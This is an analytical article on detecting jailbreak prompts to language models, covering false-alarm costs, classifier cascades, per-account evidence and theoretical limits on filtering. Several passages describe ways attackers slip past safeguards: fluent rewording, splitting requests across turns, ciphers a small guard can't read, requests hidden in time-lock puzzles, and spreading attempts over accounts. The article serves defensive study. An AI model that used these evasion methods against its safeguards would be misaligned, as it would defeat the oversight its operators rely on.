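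Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safeguards that cover far more, including cybersecurity and most of biology. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Neither figure measures how common attacks are. If the true rate were one in 10,000, only 8% of the flags from a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be correct. This problem is hard to see in test sets where attacks make up several per cent of the prompts, as they did in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's stream.

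### What a false alarm costs

In the first row of the table, the detector raises 111 false alarms for each attack it flags. Blocking every flagged prompt is worthwhile only if stopping one attack does more good than refusing 111 harmless requests does harm. That may well be true for an assistant that could help somebody build a biological weapon, but it clearly isn't for one that might only say something rude.

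Anthropic made that choice with Fable 5. Its classifiers respond to the content of a request rather than its oddness, but a mistaken block affects the user in the same way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though the company considers them probably harmless. Later, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

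The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A retrained classifier later cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the earlier blocks therefore stopped requests that the company was willing to allow two months later. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of the less capable Opus 5.

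When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead, which is much better for the user than a refusal. But a mistaken block can affect the whole conversation, because the weaker model stays selected until the user switches back, and the original request, still in the conversation, may then trigger the check again. Anthropic also charges for some requests blocked before any answer appears, in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

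Users can at least see these switches. When a filter acts secretly, they can't tell a false alarm from a bad answer, so they can't report it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to make visible the safeguards that restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

If a flag only triggers a second check, a false alarm uses some computing time and may cause a short delay. If it only adds an entry to a log, a false alarm may not affect the user, but somebody has to review the log. At one minute per entry, the 100,800 flags in the first row would take 1,680 hours to read, and any successful attack would already have happened by then. The log also contains private conversations, most of them harmless.

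### Cascades

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every input, then a more demanding check on only the inputs that the first one flags. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did this with an entropy gate and a guard model. The first check can raise many false alarms because the second can correct them, but it must miss few attacks because the second never receives the ones it misses.

The overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on the attacks passed to it. In the third row of the table, the perplexity filter flags 10% of harmless prompts and 260 of the 1,000 attacks. Using it as the first stage would cut the guard model's workload by about 90%, but even a perfect guard would then stop only 260 attacks. A guard with 80% recall that checked every prompt would stop 800.

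NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers use perplexity checks without a second stage. The toolkit can also have a language model review each prompt, but NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends perplexity checks as a cheaper and faster alternative. A developer who replaces the review with these checks has no model assessing what prompts mean, unless another safeguard includes one.

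NVIDIA gives example thresholds for two checks. The first flags a prompt whose beginning or end has a perplexity above 1,845.65, or about 10.9 bits per token, so a harmless user can set it off by writing strangely. The second is the length-to-perplexity rule described earlier, which puts no limit on the effect of length. If someone pastes an article of length 5,000 and asks for a summary, the rule flags it whenever its perplexity is below about 56, as it would be for plenty of competent prose.

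Anthropic's cascade uses a different first stage. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

The newer system's first stage is a linear probe on the hidden states of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it generates text. The probe learns from labelled examples, so it measures resemblance to harmful exchanges, and a strange but harmless message needn't score high. Smoothing the scores across neighbouring tokens prevents a single spike from triggering the probe. The model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that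 a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. It reads the prompt and the reply together. This helps it detect requests that an attacker has scattered through harmless text, because the protected model often has to reassemble the pieces before it can answer. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

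On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one escalation in 110. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have stopped about 55,000 exchanges per million, compared with 500 for the whole system.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, and human testers tried to break each one. A serious jailbreak here is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

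| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Refusals on live traffic | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

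In the third design, the first stage used 77% of the total computation because it had to read all the traffic, although about 10% went on to the second stage. Replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of that computation.

The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published in 2025, but they measured the older design's rate themselves at 0.073%. Two of the designs also refused less than the final one. The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the last three designs. At the third design's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, so finding one is not surprising.

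Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. Topic seems a better basis for a cascade than odd text, because someone who wants help with a pathogen eventually has to discuss biology but can do so in ordinary language.

### Narrow services

Odd text is more informative when harmless users nearly all want the same few things. Customers of a bank's assistant ask about balances, cards and payments, whereas ordinary users of a general chatbot may send poetry, code or a chemistry lesson.

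Suppose 2% of the attacks on either service contain program code. If 5% of harmless messages to the general chatbot also contain code, finding code in a message multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.4, which is slight evidence that the message is harmless. If only 0.01% of harmless messages to the bank contain code, finding it multiplies the odds by 200. If one in a thousand messages to the bank is an attack, about one in six of those containing code would be an attack. These figures are invented, but they show how much the strength of the evidence can depend on the service.

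To judge whether text is unusual for a service, a developer needs a reference distribution for that service. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) describes giving each department of an organisation its own safeguards, which could include a perplexity limit based on that department's normal messages. NVIDIA offers topic control separately from jailbreak detection. A topic check is often more suitable than a perplexity limit, because a sonnet sent to a bank's chatbot is odd in its subject and form, but its wording may be predictable.

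False alarms also do less harm in a narrow service. If a customer asks the bank's assistant to debug a spreadsheet formula, the assistant can reply that it only handles banking, without judging the customer's motives, and the customer loses little. But an attacker can also write like a customer. Someone trying to extract another person's account details would write about accounts in the language of a routine complaint, and the message would fit the reference distribution very well.

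### Many requests from one account

A single flag is weak evidence, but several flags from one account can be much stronger. Suppose a filter flags 1% of a harmless user's messages and 30% of an attacker's. One flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least three flags in 20 messages is about 0.1% for the harmless user and 96% for the attacker, so that result multiplies the odds by nearly 1,000.

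Independence is a poor assumption, though, because a programmer who pastes error logs every day may set off the filter with 30% of messages and would look exactly like the attacker in this calculation. Comparing an account with its own history would help avoid flagging the programmer, but it would be useless for new accounts and would also flag people who change jobs.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) faces the same difficulty with whole streams of traffic. It monitors a safety classifier's scores for a change in distribution. One version of its alarm has a guaranteed false-alarm rate only if harmless requests are equally likely to arrive in any order. Real requests come in long conversations and sudden bursts, so the guarantee may fail. A stream from one person is likely to be even more repetitive.

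What the flagged prompts have in common can be more revealing than how many there are. An automated search against a live service produces many near-identical prompts, and a person looking for a jailbreak may reword the same refused request for hours. In Cunningham and colleagues' test of the final design, testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak. An attacker who needed close to that many attempts would leave a conspicuous record, even if the successful prompt read like an ordinary question.

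Anthropic relies partly on such trails. It keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests and to identify false positives. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of requests), and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before people use them at scale. Keeping the data reduces privacy for all users, although the company logs human access to it and promises not to train models on it.

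A user's account can also provide evidence that their messages don't. Professional security testers do much of what attackers do, and Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A verified account can therefore justify allowing a request that would be suspicious from an unknown user.

Attackers can weaken all of this by spreading their attempts over many accounts, or by developing an attack on an open model they run themselves. Someone who copies a working prompt from a public forum may need to send only one message, which leaves no pattern to find.

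## Theoretical limits of detecting attacks from input statistics

A detector that receives a single message from an unknown sender has only the text as evidence. A better scoring model or threshold would remove some of its errors. Researchers have proved in several ways that no improvement would remove the others, though some of the proofs rest on assumptions that few real filters or attackers meet.

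### The same words from two people

A chemistry teacher preparing a safety lesson and a poisoner planning a murder can both ask, in exactly the same words, which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. A detector that works from the text alone gives both messages the same score, whether it uses perplexity, hidden states or a guard model. Adding randomness doesn't help, because both messages then have the same chance of being flagged.

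The argument assumes that the detector receives only the text and that the text doesn't determine what the sender wants. Even a perfect detector could then report only the share of people sending those words who mean harm. If 3 of every 1,000 people who ask a given question are poisoners, the detector would report 0.3%, and flagging the question would be wrong for the other 997.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which studies detection in changing traffic, assumes that a prompt's label, benign or malicious, stays the same over time. That is reasonable if the label describes the request, but not if it describes the sender's purpose. After a poisoning makes the news, thousands of curious readers may ask the same question a poisoner would ask, in the same words, which lowers the share of poisoners among the people asking it.

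A developer can still refuse a request because of what the answer would let somebody do, regardless of who asks, and probably should refuse requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. The argument also has little force for text that almost nobody sends innocently. Most people who append an optimised suffix to a harmful request are attackers or safety testers, so the suffix is strong evidence of an attack or a test. Text is weakest as evidence of intent when many people ask the same question for good reasons and a few ask it for bad ones.

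### A ceiling on recall

Attackers as a group don't send exactly what harmless users send, and a detector can exploit the difference. Total variation distance measures how large it is. Let $A(E)$ be the probability that an attack falls in some set of inputs $E$, and $H(E)$ the probability that a harmless input does. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, gives the same definition for human and machine writing:

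$$\mathrm{TV}(A,H)=\max_E |A(E)-H(E)|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A detector flags some set of inputs $F$, so its recall is $A(F)$ and its false-positive rate is $H(F)$. Therefore

$$\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}=A(F)-H(F)$$
$$\le \max_E|A(E)-H(E)|=\mathrm{TV}(A,H)$$

With a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 11%. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) obtains the bound from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics, and also gives a ceiling on AUROC:

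$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

A distance of 0.1 allows an AUROC of at most 0.595.

The same bounds apply to a single statistic such as perplexity, with the distance taken between its distributions for attacks and for harmless inputs. That distance can't exceed the distance between the texts themselves, because every set of scores corresponds to a set of texts. Suppose that a detector knows only which of three bands a prompt's perplexity falls in (the figures are invented):

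| Perplexity | Harmless inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 38% | 33% |
| Above 1,000 | 2% | 12% |

Only the top band contains a larger share of all attacks than of all harmless inputs. The difference is ten percentage points, so the distance is 0.1. Flagging everything in that band gives a recall of 12% and a false-positive rate of 2%, which is the highest recall the bound allows at that rate. Flagging a random half of the band would lower the false-positive rate to 1%, but recall would fall to 6%, well below the 11% the bound allows.

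Measured results also set a lower bound on the distance between attacks and ordinary inputs. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier detected suffix attacks almost perfectly using perplexity and length, so these features separated the attack sample from the ordinary one by about 0.99. The classifier's failure on human-written attacks sets no lower bound.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the AUROC ceiling is tight, meaning that some detector reaches it for some pair of distributions. The detector in the proof scores each text by how improbable it is as human writing. It succeeds because the machine text constructed for the proof includes sequences that people never write. Improbability is therefore an excellent score for detecting attacks that use text harmless users don't write, and optimised suffixes come fairly close to that.

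But attackers choose their wording, so they can shrink the distance between their prompts and harmless ones. An attacker who copied the distribution of harmless prompts perfectly would reduce it to zero, but would then ask for forbidden help no more often than harmless users do. To ask more often, an attacker has to depart from ordinary traffic somewhere. It is fairly easy to keep that departure from showing up in the perplexity score. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted attack searches to do this, the searches succeeded somewhat less often and took more computing time. A person who writes fluent prose avoids both drawbacks.

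Hiding the subject is harder. If 90% of the attacks on a service have to mention pathogens and 5% of harmless messages mention them, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.85, however the attackers phrase the rest. Attackers can reduce this distance with vague wording or by splitting the request over several turns, but they will probably get less useful answers and have to do more of the work themselves.

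A detector can be more accurate when it examines many messages from one source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves this for a detector that counts how many of $n$ independent messages fall in a set of texts that harmless users send with probability $p$ and attackers with probability $p+\delta$. If the threshold is halfway between the two expected counts, false alarms and missed attacks each have a probability of at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is less than 0.7% for 1,000 messages. For 100 messages it is 61%, which guarantees very little, although the true error rates would usually be lower. The proof also assumes that the messages are independent, but messages from one account rarely are.

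### Improbable and atypical

A perplexity filter flags improbable text, which is different from atypical text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because replacing any tail with a head raises the probability. That sequence has a surprisal of 73.7 bits. Any particular sequence with the expected 60 heads and 40 tails has a surprisal of 97.1 bits, so all heads is about 11 million times as probable.

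Nobody would expect to see 100 heads, though, because only one sequence has them. About 10^28 sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of 8%.

Information theorists call a sequence $x$ of $N$ tosses typical if its average surprisal is close to the entropy $H$ of one toss, within some small margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(x)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

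A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.971 bits per toss. A sequence of all heads averages only 0.737 bits of surprisal per toss, which is too low to be typical. It also has the lowest perplexity of any sequence, so a filter that sets only an upper limit on perplexity would pass it before any other. Similarly, GPT-2 gave a low perplexity to prompts ending in a row of exclamation marks.

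Researchers found the same problem with images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a model trained on pictures of clothing assigns a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They attribute this to the model learning how neighbouring pixels relate, which doesn't depend much on what the picture shows.

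*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing typicality instead. The test averages the surprisal of a batch of images and flags the batch if that average is too far from the training average in either direction. With a model trained on photos of house numbers, it flagged 98% of pairs of animal and vehicle photos and 1% of pairs of new house-number photos. With a model trained on the animal and vehicle photos, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number photos and every batch of ten house-number photos.

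The test also failed badly in some cases. One of the models, PixelCNN, predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token. When the researchers trained it on images of clothing, the test flagged every batch of ten handwritten digits but only 1% of batches of 25 printed letters, because the letters had almost the same surprisals as the clothing. A prompt filter usually has only one input to work with, which is the hardest case for such a test, although the many tokens in a long prompt partly compensate.

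### When a perfect model isn't enough

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any test on single inputs, there is some kind of outlier it detects no better than guessing, even if the distribution of normal inputs is known exactly. For example, suppose someone fakes a series of coin tosses by drawing the number of heads from the correct distribution but always putting the heads first. Anyone would spot the pattern, but a surprisal test would have an AUROC of 0.5. Every sequence with the same number of heads has the same probability, so the fakes have exactly the same distribution of surprisals as real tosses. Counting the switches between heads and tails would catch this fake but miss others.

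They also doubt that typicality is the right definition of normal. Replacing one 60-head sequence in the coin's typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable, so small size and high probability are not reasons to prefer the original set.

Image models sometimes assign higher probability to outliers than to normal images, and one proposed explanation is that the models are slightly wrong. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 outliers that never occur. If a model mistakenly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the outliers, each outlier gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each normal image. Yet the model's average surprisal on normal images rises by only 0.01 in natural logarithms. With only 100 outliers, misplacing 0.01% of the probability is enough. A language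 model can therefore predict ordinary text very well and still rate some strange strings as more probable than ordinary text.

A more accurate model can be a worse detector when normal inputs and outliers overlap. In one experiment, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a trained image model as the true distribution, which gave them exact densities, and tested it on photographs of celebrities. The exact densities gave an AUROC of 0.96, while those from a poorly trained imitation of the model gave 0.98.

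Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model's densities don't reliably identify anomalies. For continuous data, a model gives a probability density, which is probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on the units. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Squares of side 0.1 and 0.9 both have a density of 1 when measured by side, but when they are measured by area, the small one has a density of 5 and the large one about 0.56, which makes the large one look like the anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking by density, including the reverse of the original.

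That proof doesn't apply directly to text, because a string has a probability rather than a density, and renaming strings doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this, but they point out that tokenisation and the choice of which inputs count as the same introduce a similar arbitrariness. If people phrase a common question in 1,024 equally likely ways, each wording has 10 bits more surprisal than the question itself, so a filter may score the wording as rare even though the meaning is common.

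The coin arguments apply to text because they already concern discrete sequences, and the arithmetic of small modelling errors applies too. The image experiments are only an analogy. Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath about whether outliers and normal images really overlap, but there is little doubt that plain-language attacks overlap with harmless requests, because a teacher and a poisoner can send the same string.

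Both papers arrive at a similar remedy, which is to say what the outliers look like. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the principled score is a likelihood ratio, the input's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another. For a prompt $x$, its logarithm is a difference of surprisals:

$$\log_2\frac{p_{\text{attack}}(x)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(x)}=s_{\text{harmless}}(x)-s_{\text{attack}}(x)$$

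A serial number with 60 bits of surprisal under both the harmless model and the attack model scores zero, however improbable it is. A suffix with 60 bits under the harmless model and 40 under the attack model scores 20, which means it is about a million (2^20) times as probable under the attack model. If both models are correct, flagging text when this probability ratio exceeds a threshold gives the highest possible recall at every false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues label tokens using a crude version of the ratio, with random tokens as the attack model. To use the ratio, a developer needs a good guess about future attacks, which a filter for unusual text was supposed to make unnecessary.

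### Filters with less computing power than the model

Some limits come from computation rather than missing information. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge program code by what it would do, and apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. For example, if a filter could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, it could be used to find out whether any harmless calculation ever ends. The filter would only need to check a program that runs the calculation and then deletes a file. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a calculation ends, so no such filter can exist.

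*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite string, a perfect filter on its output exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. Otherwise, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. Real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a list of every forbidden string would in principle be a perfect filter, though an impossibly long one. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, but they note that antivirus developers struggle with the same question in practice.

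Their second argument works for bounded text. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code to its answer, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Any output could then be forbidden text in some unknown code, so a consistent filter must block everything or nothing. The conclusion follows, but the third premise is very strong, since it forbids even a weather report if some code could turn it into a bomb recipe. Glukhov and colleagues state that the result covers only outputs and doesn't prove that filtering inputs is impossible.

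Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about inputs in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that harmless prompts vary widely, that the filter is much faster than the model and can't look inside it, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle lets its maker quickly lock a message that nobody else can open without a set amount of computation.

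Their puzzle squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, with 77 as the product, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which can be replaced by its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. With huge primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

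Ball and colleagues conclude that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a source of attacks and a model for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the attacks from the harmless prompts. Their proof takes a program that writes prompts by choosing randomly among possible next tokens, and replaces the random choices with the bits of a harmful request locked in a puzzle. The bits look random to anyone who hasn't opened the puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the bits from the text, opens the puzzle and follows the request. The total variation distance between attacks and harmless prompts may be large, since a slow enough detector could separate them by opening the puzzles. But a fast filter's AUROC would be close to 0.5 on perplexity or any other statistic it had time to compute.

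Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior is contrived, and no ordinary chatbot is known to search its prompts for puzzles. The theorem rules out a single recipe for building a fast external filter for every possible model, but it doesn't show that a filter for a particular existing model must fail.

The theorem still describes a real disadvantage. An attacker can hide a request in anything that the model can work out and the filter can't. A common example is a cipher that a large model can read but a small guard can't. Ball and colleagues argue that making the filter as capable as the model defeats the filter's purpose, because a developer could then use the filter in place of the model and would still have to ensure that the filter was safe. This argument seems hasty, because a probe on the model's hidden states, as in Anthropic's cascade, uses computation that the model has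 already done. The theorem excludes such access by assumption.

Another recent impossibility result, *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), applies to defences that rewrite prompts, not to filters that block them. It gives a computer-checked proof that a rewriting rule can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts alone and changes similar prompts in similar ways. Suppose that prompts are points on a line and those below 1 are safe. A rule that leaves every point below 1 in place, and has no jumps, must also leave 1 in place, and 1 isn't safe. A filter makes such a jump when it blocks a prompt, and Bhatt and colleagues list classifiers that reject inputs among the defences their theorems don't cover.

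### Weak attackers, average traffic and combined evidence

Real attackers have limited skill and money, and most will never construct a time-lock puzzle. Some defences explicitly rely on this. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which rewrites prompts according to a rule, doesn't claim to withstand an attacker who knows the rule and can optimise against it, as opposed to one who knows only that some defence exists. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds that jailbreaks collected from the internet become separable from harmless prompts in a model's early layers. However, its training and test jailbreaks trace back to the same public collection, and none came from an automated search.

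This reply works well for people who paste old attacks and for gibberish suffixes whose makers don't know about the filter. It fails once a skilled attacker publishes an attack that passes the filter, because everyone else can copy it, and it is little help against fluent prose even before then.

The computational results are proofs about the worst case, so they imply little about average traffic. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem sets no positive lower limit on the average error. A filter could be wrong about one string of each length, and so make infinitely many mistakes, without a user ever encountering one. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), which presents an impossibility theorem for prompt injection, likewise says that training can improve average behaviour without guaranteeing the worst case. But attackers look for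 a filter's mistakes, and a rare error becomes common once they find it and reuse it.

This reply does not apply to the total variation bound, because the bound already concerns averages over the attacks and harmless inputs a service receives. But the distance depends on which harmless inputs those are, as Nikolenko and colleagues found when they switched from routine chat to harmless inputs that resemble attacks.

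A detector can also combine many kinds of evidence, which can help a great deal. *SoK* lists text statistics, inferred intent, the model's output, its hidden states and its gradients, which describe how the model's behaviour would respond to small changes. Suppose, for example, that half of all attacks are long with low perplexity and half are short with high perplexity, while half of harmless prompts are long with high perplexity and half are short with low perplexity. Neither length nor perplexity alone can distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, but together they separate the two groups perfectly.

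However many statistics a detector combines, their joint distance can't exceed the distance between the texts. The same limit applies to hidden states and outputs if the model computes them from the text alone. With them, a fast filter doesn't have to repeat the model's work, which answers much of Ball and colleagues' argument, but they contain no information about the sender that isn't already in the text. To tell the teacher from the poisoner, the detector would need evidence from outside the message, such as a verified account or a history of earlier requests.
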